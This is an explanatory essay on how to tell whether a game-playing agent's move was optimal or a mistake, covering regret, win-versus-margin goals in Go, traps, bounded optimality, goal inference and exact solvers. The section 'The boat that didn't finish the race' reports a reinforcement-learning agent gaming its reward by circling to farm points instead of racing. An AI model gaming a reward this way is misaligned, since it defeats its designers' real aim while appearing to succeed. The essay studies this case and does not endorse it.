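# How to establish whether a game-playing agent's move was optimal or mistaken

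## What counts as a mistake in a game

In game theory, a mistake is a move that gives up a result the player could have forced. In most positions of most interesting games, however, nobody knows which results a player can force. This makes it hard to judge computer programs that play chess, Go and many other board games better than any human. Some of their moves surprise strong human players, who sometimes cannot explain them. Anyone studying such a move has to decide whether it is a mistake or a good move that they don't understand.

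A well-known case is the 44th move by IBM's chess machine Deep Blue in the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion. It was a rook move that puzzled Kasparov, who attributed it to "superior intelligence", according to *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website. One of the machine's designers later said that a glitch had kept the program from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random one, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. Boyd, of the University of Houston, also reports a bug. It is doubtful how much the move shook Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, describe him as exuberant after that game and say his suspicions came after the second.

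A bug explains why Deep Blue chose a random move, one move before it lost the game, but not whether that move was a mistake. If the position was already lost, the random move didn't change the result and was not a mistake in the game-theoretic sense. Schaeffer and Plaat mention that Deep Blue could still have drawn after the queens came off the board around move 35. The real mistake may well be an earlier, less famous move.

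### Positions, values and regret

A game's rules fix the starting position, the legal moves in every position, the positions in which play ends, and the outcome in each of those (Epstein, 2022, *Playing for More than the Win*). A position includes whose turn it is. The game tree shows every possible course of play, with the starting position at the top, a branch for each legal move, and finished games at the tips. The simplest case is a game in which two players take turns, see the whole board and roll no dice, and one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

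A position's value comes from reasoning backward from the end of the game. A finished game is worth whatever the rules award. One move before the end, the player to move can pick the best of the finished games within reach, so that position has a definite value too. Two moves before the end, the player can work out what the opponent will pick, and the same reasoning continues back to the start. The value found this way is the position's game-theoretic value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly from there on. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in such a game either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw, so chess has a value, although nobody knows it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) starts from Zermelo's result.

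Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, state the backward reasoning as a recursion. In slightly simplified form, let V*(s) be the value of position s to the player whose turn it is, and let Q*(s,a) be what move a is worth to that player if both sides play perfectly afterwards. Then

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) among the legal moves a

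Q*(s,a) = −V*(s′), where s′ is the position after a

The minus sign appears because the turn passes to the opponent. If a ends the game, Q*(s,a) is simply the result. A move is optimal when Q*(s,a) equals V*(s), or in plain words when it gives nothing away. What any other move gives away is its regret:

regret(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

With three possible results, regret can only be 0, 1 or 2. A move that turns a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss, has a regret of 1, and a move that turns a win into a loss has a regret of 2. A mistake is a move with regret above zero. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses this criterion to count human errors in chess endgames, and *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues) applies it to strong programs.

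A very small tree is enough to see the definitions at work. The first player chooses between moves A and B, and the opponent's reply ends the game. After A the replies are worth +1 or −1 to the first player; after B they are worth 0 or +1. A perfect opponent answers A with the −1 reply and B with the 0 reply. So A is worth −1, B is worth 0, the starting position is worth 0, and A has regret 0 − (−1) = 1. Against a weaker opponent the game can of course end in other ways:

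| Moves played | Result for first player | First player's regret | Opponent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the −1 reply | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, then the +1 reply | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, then the 0 reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then the +1 reply | +1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the first player wins even though A was a mistake. A spectator who saw only that game might well call A a brilliant attempt to win.

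Every unfinished position has at least one optimal move, and it may have many. Anderson and colleagues counted the legal moves and the mistakes in millions of endgame positions, using a tablebase (a stored exact solution of all chess positions with few pieces). Positions with exactly one mistake among the legal moves were especially common, as were those with exactly one move that was not a mistake. When only one legal move is a mistake, the fact that a program passed over the expected move is hardly evidence that it made a mistake.

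The most disputed move of the Deep Blue match seems to have been one of several good moves. In the second game, the machine played the quiet pawn capture 36.axb5 instead of going after pawns with its queen. Kasparov found this so unbelievable in a machine that he accused the IBM team of cheating. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, re-examined the position with Komodo 8, a much later chess engine (a program that analyses positions). Komodo's analysis supported 36.axb5, but it also showed that the queen move 36.Qb6 kept a strong advantage if White followed it with a bishop move instead of taking pawns. Its scores for the two lines were 0.84 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn. The true value of a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so if both moves win, neither has any regret, even if the engine scores one higher. Anderson and colleagues give this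 as their reason for not using engine scores to label human errors.

### What the result of a game proves

Regrets and results are tied together by simple bookkeeping. Pick one player and follow the value of the position to that player through the game. When this player moves, the value falls by exactly the regret of the move, since it was V*(s) before and is Q*(s,a) after. When the opponent moves, the opponent's value falls by the regret of that move, so the first player's value rises by the same amount. Now add up all the changes from the first move to the last. Every value in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, which leaves

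final result = starting value − sum of one's own regrets + sum of the opponent's regrets

The second row of the table gives 0 − 1 + 2 = +1, as expected. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) call a more general form of this result the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first statements of the lemma and proves a version by the same cancelling sum. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) derives a version for two-player games in which chance can affect the next position. In that version, the equality holds only on average.

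A player who loses from a drawn position has regrets that add up to 1 more than the opponent's, so at least one of the loser's moves was a mistake. The sum doesn't identify which moves were mistakes. After a sixty-move loss, any of the loser's sixty moves could be one. Winning proves even less about the winner's moves, because it shows only that the opponent's regrets added up to more. The winner's total may also be large.

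Deep Blue's win in the second game shows how this can happen. Kasparov resigned, and by the next day analysts had found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. *Man vs Machine* traces the chance to Deep Blue's 44th move, which put the king on the wrong square. Suppose three things, none of which has been exactly proved: that this analysis is right, that Deep Blue was winning before the king move, and that chess is a draw from the start. Then Deep Blue had a regret of at least 1 in a game it won. Kasparov's regrets came to at least 2, one for getting into a lost position and one for resigning a drawn one, if resignation counts as a move. Schaeffer and Plaat write that Kasparov made no obvious error and seems to have lost through a series of passive moves. That may be how the game felt, but exact values don't decline gradually, so on the same assumptions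 one particular move turned a draw into a loss, even if no annotator could point to it.

We can sometimes infer that mistakes occurred even when nobody knows the starting position's value. Haque and colleagues observe that when strong programs play against themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. Perfect play from a given starting position always gives the same result, so some of those games must contain mistakes.

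Results are most informative when the opponent plays perfectly. The opponent's regrets are then zero, so any shortfall from the starting value comes from the player's own mistakes. Boige and colleagues apply this to Connect Four, the game of dropping discs into a grid to get four in a row. They had their agents play an exact solver, a program that returns the true value of any position, from 406 fixed openings, and counted the games that ended worse for the agent than the opening's value. The agent made at least one mistake in each of those games and, by the identity, none in the others.

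In a lost position, where V*(s) is −1, every legal move is worth −1 and has zero regret, so none can be a mistake. Anderson and colleagues removed such positions from their data for this reason, and Haque and colleagues ignored them too. Some moves in a lost position set the opponent harder problems than others, so the convention can feel wrong to a chess player, but V* measures only the result under perfect play.

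### Ugly moves, slow wins and bad luck

People call moves mistakes for several reasons unrelated to regret, one being that the move looks ugly. Schaeffer and Plaat recall that commentators in 1997 loved to make fun of Deep Blue's "computer" moves. In the fifth game, many spectators expected Kasparov to win, but Deep Blue attacked his king instead of stopping a pawn he was pushing towards promotion, and drew by perpetual check.

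A move can delay a win without changing the result. Some *Connect Four* solvers make this delay easy to measure because they report speed as well as outcome. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses one by Pascal Pons whose score is positive for a forced win, negative for a forced loss and larger the sooner the win comes. On the standard board of 42 squares, a player who wins with the next disc when m discs are already down scores (43 − m)/2. With 11 discs down, an immediate win scores 16. A player who overlooks it and wins a turn later, with 13 down, scores 15. The slower move loses one point for speed, but its regret is zero if only the result counts.

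Some exact solvers determine only who wins. The one that Boige and colleagues use for Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, plays arbitrarily when every move loses. Its moves in such positions may look bad, but they are not mistakes under the definition.

In a game without chance, a player who makes no mistakes never does worse than the value of the starting position, because the opponent's mistakes can only help. A player who loses therefore either made a mistake or started from a lost position. A player can still be lucky if the opponent fails to punish a mistake. Correct play from a good position can lose only through bad luck, which requires dice or hidden cards.

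### What the agent computes, and why substitutes are needed

A playing program normally has none of these exact quantities. Many current agents follow AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi that DeepMind published in 2018. Its core is a neural network with two outputs. The first, the policy, gives each legal move a probability that roughly reflects how promising the move looks before the program looks ahead. The second, the value estimate, is a learned prediction of the result from the position. A good estimate approximates the game-theoretic value, but estimates can be badly wrong.

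Tree search means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a sequence of moves, favouring those that the policy rates highly or that have scored well so far, while giving some weight to moves that have rarely been tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the scores of the moves that led there. The program then chooses its move according to how often the simulations visited each one.

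In self-play, an agent trains on games it plays against itself. In the procedure Boige and colleagues describe, the policy learns to match the search's visit counts, and the value estimate learns to predict how each game ended. By the accounting identity, the final result equals the exact value of an earlier position only if the two sides' later regrets cancel, so the agent's own mistakes distort the results it learns from.

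Exact values would avoid these problems, but they are rarely available. Connect Four has about 10¹² positions, and the solver that Boige and colleagues use needs less than a second for any of them. Hex on a 7×7 board has about 10²² positions and requires a solver that exploits the game's special structure. Boige and colleagues had no practical exact solver for Othello, or for Go even on a 9×9 board. Chess has complete tables for positions with up to seven pieces, but Haque and colleagues say that no human or computer knows what perfect play is in openings and middlegames. A "solved" game, as Epstein explains, is typically one for which an algorithm can always win or draw for one player whatever the opponent does. Checkers is solved only in this sense, so its solution need not include the value of every position that two fallible players might reach.

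For most surprising moves, the exact value is unknown, so people have to use a substitute. They check the move with a stronger search, read the agent's own value estimates, ask human experts, or look for contradictions among the agent's judgements. Any of these methods can label a good move a mistake or miss a bad one. Researchers can measure how often that happens in the few games and endgames where exact values are known.

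## Optimal for which goal, opponent and time limit

A move's game-theoretic value depends only on whether it leads to a win, draw or loss against a perfect opponent, regardless of how long the player has to think. These criteria are choices, and changing any of them can turn the same move in the same position from optimal to mistaken, or the reverse. Calling a move optimal is therefore incomplete without specifying the player's goal, the opponent and the amount of computation available.

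### Winning, or winning by more

Go shows best how much depends on the goal, because every finished game has both a winner and a margin. The players surround territory, and White receives bonus points, called komi, for moving second. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, give 9 as the fair komi on a 7×7 board. In other words, perfect play gives Black a lead of 9 points on the board. Suppose Black slips and lets that lead shrink to 7. In points, the regret is 2 whatever the komi. In wins, it depends on the komi:

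| Komi | Result with perfect play | Result after the slip | Regret in points | Regret in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Black wins by 3.5 | Black wins by 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 7.5 | Black wins by 1.5 | White wins by 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9.5 | White wins by 0.5 | White wins by 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

A perfect player never has to choose between winning and maximizing the margin. A win is a margin above zero, so whenever a win is available, the move that guarantees the largest margin also guarantees the win. The two goals conflict only when the player is unsure how the game will go.

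Suppose move A wins by 20 points with probability 0.95, and move B wins by half a point with probability 0.99. A player who maximises the chance of winning is right to pick B, and a player who maximises the average margin is right to pick A. A's wins contribute 0.95 × 20 = 19 points to its average, while B's contribute 0.99 × 0.5, or about half a point. A has the higher average however large the losses are. The worst possible loss on a full 19×19 board with a komi of 7.5 is 368.5 points. If every loss after A were that bad, A's average would still be about 0.6, and B's can't reach 0.5.

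AlphaGo and the programs modelled on it were rewarded in training for winning, regardless of the margin. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) notes that AlphaGo was famous for "slack" moves, which gave away points for no visible reason. Observers first thought these moves were mistakes. They later realised that the network's training did not favour efficient moves over wasteful ones once the win was secure.

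A formula from Morandin and colleagues shows how little a wasted point matters to such a program. They model the chance of winning as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the expected lead after komi and β measures how settled the game is. Take β = 0.5 and a move that throws away two points. In an even position the chance of winning falls from 50% to 27%. With a lead of 10 points it falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, and with a lead of 20 points from 99.995% to 99.988%. Ordinary errors in the network's estimates will swamp a difference as small as the last one, so the choice between the efficient move and the slack one is close to arbitrary.

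According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, this "safe play" starts at a winning chance of roughly 98%. In one online game they analysed, White played almost perfectly until reaching that level at about move 86. After that, White's moves became less sharp, but the winning chance stayed the same. The researchers took this change to sloppier-looking play as one sign that White was secretly copying an engine.

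A program's bad moves look stranger when it is losing. In the game AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, it made threats that he could easily refute. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf attributes this to the way the search averages its simulations. Suppose a threat fails against the obvious reply but wins if the opponent plays elsewhere. If 4% of the simulations try replies elsewhere, the threat appears to win about 4% of the time, so the search prefers it to a sensible move that shows 2%, even though the opponent will make the obvious reply. Kierulf suggests judging such a threat by the best reply alone, as the backward reasoning behind V* does. His explanation is an outsider's, but it fits the moves AlphaGo made.

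If the position was already lost, those threats had zero regret in wins. They could still be bad moves by other standards, since a refuted threat usually loses points or uses up a chance that might have mattered later. To avoid such moves, Kierulf's program SmartGo makes the komi more favourable in its calculations until the game looks winnable, then plays the moves that would win with that komi. This keeps the score close enough for the program to win if the opponent makes a mistake. Similarly, Morandin and colleagues' program SAI can add imaginary points when it is behind and subtract them when it is ahead. This brings the chance of winning back towards 50%, where a two-point difference has a noticeable effect on it.

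An agent rewarded directly for its margin of victory may risk a narrow win for a bigger one. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of reward on a 9×9 board, using 1.4 million self-play games. The program lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, although it had a clear advantage in several of them. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried for a bigger margin when it could have won narrowly, and lost. It also scored only 15.5% against one of the stronger SAI networks in the comparison, which had learned from wins and losses. This was a single training run that stalled early, so some of the overreaching may just be weak play, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of A and B.

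KataGo, the program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, then adds a term for the margin that flattens out as the margin grows. For most of its training the weight on that term was 0.4, so the margin can change the total by at most 0.8, while the difference between winning and losing is 2. A certain win by half a point therefore always beats a certain loss. But in the example above, the win term favours B by only 0.98 to 0.90, and a 20-point margin can make up that gap. KataGo could reasonably play A, and an observer who counts only wins would call that move an error.

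### The boat that didn't finish the race

Go players at least agree that a win is better than a loss and more points are better than fewer. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward did not match its designers' aim. The researchers trained it on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. They assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

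The boat's turn into the lagoon was a good move for scoring points but a terrible one for the race. Both verdicts are correct, because each uses the regret for a different reward. DeepMind (2020) goes further and says that circling was the optimal policy for the points reward. OpenAI's evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that circling earned more points than completing the course normally could, since some other loop might have earned even more.

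DeepMind treats the targets as an example of reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. These bonuses can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based", meaning roughly that each bonus equals the change in some number assigned to the agent's situation, such as its distance along the course. Circling would then have earned the boat nothing, because it would return to the number it started with and its bonuses would cancel, much as the intermediate values cancel in the sum of regrets.

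### Traps and weaker partners

Against a fallible opponent, a move that loses to perfect play can be the better choice. In the small tree of the previous section, move A loses to the right reply and wins after the wrong one, while move B draws or wins. Let a be the chance that this particular opponent goes wrong after A, and b the chance after B. On average A is then worth 2a − 1 and B is worth b, so A is the better try when

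a > (1 + b)/2

If the opponent never makes a mistake after B, A is worth playing only if it succeeds more than half the time. That threshold rises to 60% if the opponent makes a mistake after B one time in five. Chess players call a move like A a trap. Its exact regret is 1 against any opponent.

People often defend a surprising move by calling it a trap. According to the inequality, that defence needs some reason to think, before the opponent replies, that this opponent would probably get it wrong. An actual mistake by the opponent is only one observation. In a lost position the requirement is much weaker, since any chance of an error is a gain. Even there, AlphaGo's threats were poor traps, because a strong professional answers them easily.

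*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) proposes a score meant to credit players for inducing errors. It weighs a player's departures from a chess engine's best moves against the player's results. In elite games, Bobby Fischer lost an estimated 0.75 points per game through such departures, where a win is worth one point, and Magnus Carlsen lost 0.66. Both players nevertheless score 157. Fischer's moves may have provoked more errors from his opponents, as Ismail suggests, but weaker opponents would produce the same pattern, and Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for the strength of their opponents.

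An experiment can control who the opponents are. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) set up chess matches between teams, each with a strong program (the senior) and a weak one (the junior). In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult each other. In the other version, a popular variant called hand and brain, the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses a move for a piece of that type. The main junior was Maia 1100, a network that imitates online players from around the 20th percentile of skill.

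The senior to beat was a small version of Leela, an open-source program built along the lines of AlphaZero. The researchers made three rivals for it:

- The tree agent adds a tree search to Maia itself, so it explores the continuations that a weak player would be likely to choose.
- The expector looks two single moves ahead, considers every combination of who might be making them, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning.
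- The attuned agent is Leela after further training in team games with Maia.

All three agents beat Leela's team in both versions. The expector did best in the tag-team games with 66.5% of the points, counting a draw as half a point, and the tree agent did best in hand and brain with about 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, without partners, the tree agent scored only 0.5%, the tag-team attuned agent 12.5% and the expector 14%.

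The researchers then used a strong engine to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning. In the expector's tag-team games, the expector lost 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela 1.16, so by the usual standard Leela was choosing better moves. But the expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move and Leela's junior 4.21, although both juniors were the same program. Compared with Leela, the expector lost 0.21 points more per move on its own moves but gained 0.84 through the juniors. Some of that gain came from leaving its partner easier positions, and some from what Hamade and colleagues call tricking, causing the opposing junior to lose more on its very next move.

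Anyone who checked the expector's moves with a chess engine would mark many as small mistakes, but they were better than Leela's moves for the game the expector was playing. Some human players choose moves the same way. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who said that when he plays as the brain, he often picks weaker moves that suit his partner better.

The advantage depended heavily on which model was the junior. Agents designed for Maia 1100 did not always beat Leela when the junior was Maia 1900, which imitates much better players, but agents designed for Maia 1900 did beat Leela with the weaker junior. The researchers suspect, but did not separately test, that the agents designed for Maia 1100 took more risks to set traps, which backfired when the stronger junior avoided them.

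Knowing the junior's strength wasn't enough either. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, to about the level of Maia 1100. Agents trained with one of the two as junior lost when paired with the other. Results were better with models of 23 individual human players. An expector that relied on the generic Maia closest in rating had a median score of 53.3% and was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. No people took part, so it is not known how well the traps would work on them.

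### The best program for the machine

A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find a perfect move, but it would lose on time long before then. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational and note that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. No real program can achieve perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant, in a game like chess. They propose judging programs instead of single moves.

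Let V(l, M, E) be the average result of program l when it runs on machine M in a set of situations E. A bounded-optimal program is one that maximises this average among all the programs that M can run:

l_opt = the program l, among those M can run, with the largest V(l, M, E)

The definition makes all three choices explicit. V sets the goal by how it scores results, E includes the opponents, and M sets the limits on computation. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with tournament chess against human grandmasters on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. The memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under the tournament clock.

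That best program will almost certainly make mistakes. Three decision procedures from the same paper show why in a simpler case. One takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure alone, by Russell and Subramanian's first theorem. Because 0.5 is an average, that procedure may still choose badly in some positions where the 7-second one, or even the 2-second one, would have chosen well. Such a move is a real mistake with positive regret, but replacing the program with any available alternative would make the overall results worse.

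How time runs out also matters. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time in 30% of cases and earns 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes in 50% of cases and earns 0.25 on average, so it is again the right one to run, even though the slower procedure earns more when it finishes.

One could also ask whether the program spent its time on the right lines of play when choosing a single move. Russell and Subramanian call this metalevel rationality. But deciding what to think about also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move.

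Bounded optimality is of little use for excusing a particular error, because nobody knows which chess program is best for a given machine. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they can't name it either. The standard can only show that a program was not using its computation as well as it could, which is the case if another program scores better on the same machine, against the same opponents and with the same time limit.

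### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't work out an agent's goal from its moves alone, no matter how many they watch. The paper is about inferring what people want, but the reasoning applies to any agent that may make mistakes.

1. Behaviour comes from a goal together with a way of pursuing it. A planner p takes a reward function R and turns it into a policy π, so that π = p(R).
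2. The most that observation can ever supply is π itself, meaning what the agent would do in every situation.
3. Every reward function is compatible with π. For any R there is a planner that produces π from it, if only one that ignores R and outputs π regardless.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the absurd ones. Every pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour generates π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. One of them combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does.
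5. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. An agent that is perfectly bad at pursuing −R acts exactly like one that is perfectly good at pursuing R, and its description is barely longer.
6. The sensible explanation, with the agent's real goal and real weaknesses, needs information that π does not contain. It is therefore more complex than the absurd ones, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

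Step 3 is a short proof. Steps 4 and 5 follow if one accepts a reasonable measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann present step 6 as a conjecture, supported by the many failed attempts to derive people's goals from their behaviour and by people's disagreement about what counts as rational.

The assumed pair of planner and goal determines which moves count as mistakes. Under the absurd pair in step 4, the agent never makes a mistake, but if both signs are reversed, every move it makes is one. The slack moves in Go are a real, milder case, because they fit both a poor planner whose goal is points and a good planner whose goal is to win. The CoastRunners boat could likewise be racing very badly or collecting targets very well.

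One objection is that an explanation's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but that person would need to know the explanation already. Their claim covers only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, take little space. These include the usual programming languages.

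People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. They call these assumptions normative and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. Their result allows such judgements to be sound, provided that the people making them acknowledge relying on more than observed behaviour.

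Looking inside the agent can help identify its goal. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a hand that only one pair of hidden cards could beat. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the winning cards. Both procedures lead to the same call, but an observer who could read them would know which one Alice was following. This works only if the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean, which is easier to establish for a short program with named variables than for a brain.

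This is much less of a problem in board games, because the rules define winning. Whether a chess move lowered V* doesn't depend on the program's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument becomes relevant when someone also wants to know, for instance, whether the program miscalculated or was correctly pursuing a different goal.

Knowing the training reward helps with that further question. Engineers know what they rewarded, and they usually also wrote the search, so they know that it picks high values over low ones. This rules out the reversed-sign explanation and supplies the assumption that behaviour alone could not. For example, AlphaGo's slack moves are poor evidence of bad planning because its reward recorded only wins. The circling in CoastRunners makes sense once we know that the game rewarded hitting targets.

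The training reward still doesn't prove what the trained agent pursues. Suppose an agent is rewarded for picking up a coin that always lies at the end of a level. It may have learned to look for the coin or to run to the end, and both produce the same behaviour during training. Moving the coin would distinguish the two only if we assume the agent is competent, because an agent that runs past the coin might be looking for it badly.

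## Checking moves against exact solutions

An exact solver can settle whether a move was a mistake even if nobody understands the move. Few games have such a solver, and the answer depends on what the solver measures. In games that do have one, researchers have found many errors by programs that play very well.

### Working backward from checkmate

A chess tablebase covers every arrangement of a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, with either side to move. A program builds it by retrograde analysis, which applies the backward reasoning behind V* to all of these positions at once:

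1. It marks every position in which the player to move is in checkmate as a loss.
2. It marks as a win every position from which some move leads to a marked loss for the opponent.
3. It marks as a loss every position that has legal moves, all of them leading to marked wins for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a full pass marks nothing new. The positions left over are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to be built first. A promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but replaces a pawn with another piece, so tables without pawns come before tables with one pawn, and so on. Lichess' *Op1*, a February 2026 post by the free chess server, explains that building the table for rook and three pawns against rook and pawn requires tables for 175 other eight-piece endings. Ignoring promotions to anything but a queen would cut that number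 to 8 but give some positions the wrong value.

revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the complete set of tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. The newer Lichess tables add the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way to promotion. These positions make up only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice.

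In May 2026, syzygy announced, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a program that could in principle build the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. The set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and its programmer doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030. Chess starts with 32 pieces, so most surprising moves occur in positions with far too many pieces for the tables to cover.

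### Searching forward from one position

A Connect Four solver can do without a complete table by searching forward from the position in question. The usual method is alpha-beta search, which follows lines of play to the end of the game but skips those that can't affect the answer. In the small tree from the first section, the first player chooses between A and B. If the solver finds that B draws, and then that the first reply it checks to A wins for the opponent, it can skip the opponent's other reply. The answer is still exact because A is worse than B whatever the other reply leads to.

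In larger trees, a solver that skips lines often finds only an upper limit on the value of a rejected move. To report the regret of every legal move, it must therefore solve each resulting position separately. This is feasible in Connect Four, where a player has at most seven legal moves per turn.

### Nim and Chomp

Nim needs no search, because a formula determines whether a position is winning or losing. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The formula uses the nim-sum, which is the sum of the heap sizes in binary without carrying, so each column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when the nim-sum is zero.

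With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum is 2:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A winning move has to bring the sum to zero, which here means flipping the middle digit of one heap. Flipping it turns 3 into 1, but it would turn 4 into 6 and 5 into 7, and players can't add counters. The only winning move therefore takes two counters from the heap of 3 and leaves 1, 4 and 5. Each of the other eleven legal moves is a mistake with a regret of 2, since Nim has no draws.

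The rule works because any move from a zero sum changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd. From any other sum, a player can restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns, which always makes that heap smaller. The empty board has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

Chomp starts with a rectangular grid. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Nobody knows a simple formula for this game, but a solver can compute a Grundy number for each position. This is the smallest of 0, 1, 2 and so on that doesn't appear among the Grundy numbers of the positions one move away. Leaving out the losing option of taking the top-left square, small cases go like this:

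- The top-left square alone has the number 0.
- A row of two squares can only become that single square, so it gets 1.
- An L of three squares can only become a row or column of two, each with the number 1, so it gets 0.
- The 2×2 board can become the L or a pair of squares, with numbers 0 and 1, so it gets 2.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes the theorem that, in any finite game where both players always have the same moves available and the last to move wins, a position with Grundy number n behaves like a Nim heap of n counters. So, as in Nim, a player facing a position with Grundy number zero loses against correct play, and a winning move leaves the opponent in such a position.

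### Why a solved game may still lack a solver

Proving who wins Chomp is much easier than finding the winning moves. If the first player takes only the bottom-right square, either that move wins or the opponent has a winning reply. Every move removes the bottom-right square, so the first player could have started with that reply, leaving the same position. The first player can therefore win on every board with more than one square, but the proof doesn't identify a winning move.

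*Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) calls a game ultra-weakly solved when a proof establishes the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution, such as the one for checkers, adds a strategy that guarantees that result. A strong solution gives the value of every legal position and a strategy that achieves it.

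Only a strong solution can grade every move, because a weak solution might not include the values of moves that its strategy never plays. That strategy may also contain mistakes. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a strategy that guarantees a draw might not win after the opponent blunders. Settling for a draw in a won position has a regret of 1.

Strong solutions take more computation than weak ones. For the Hawaiian board game Konane, Siefke (2026) sought weak solutions for boards up to 8×8 but strong ones only up to 6×6. Nobody has solved chess even weakly, but chess tablebases amount to strong solutions of endings with few pieces.

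### Awari programs that were supposed to be nearly perfect

Awari is an African game in which players sow 48 stones around twelve pits and try to capture more than 24. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) worked backward through all 889 billion reachable positions on a computer with 144 processors. The computation took 51 hours and showed that perfect play leads to a draw.

They then graded the eight games that the programs MARVIN and SOFTWARI played for the championship at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Both programs had opening books and exact tables for positions with up to 34 stones, and observers expected nearly optimal play. MARVIN chose a correct move 82% of the time and SOFTWARI 87%. Only two of the eight games were free of errors. Some errors came from the opening books, as early as the third move.

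A move counts as wrong here if it allows fewer captures than possible. The programs lost about a quarter of a stone per move on average, and Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to the database by about 27 to 21. But a player needs only 25 stones to win, so many of these errors may not have changed a result.

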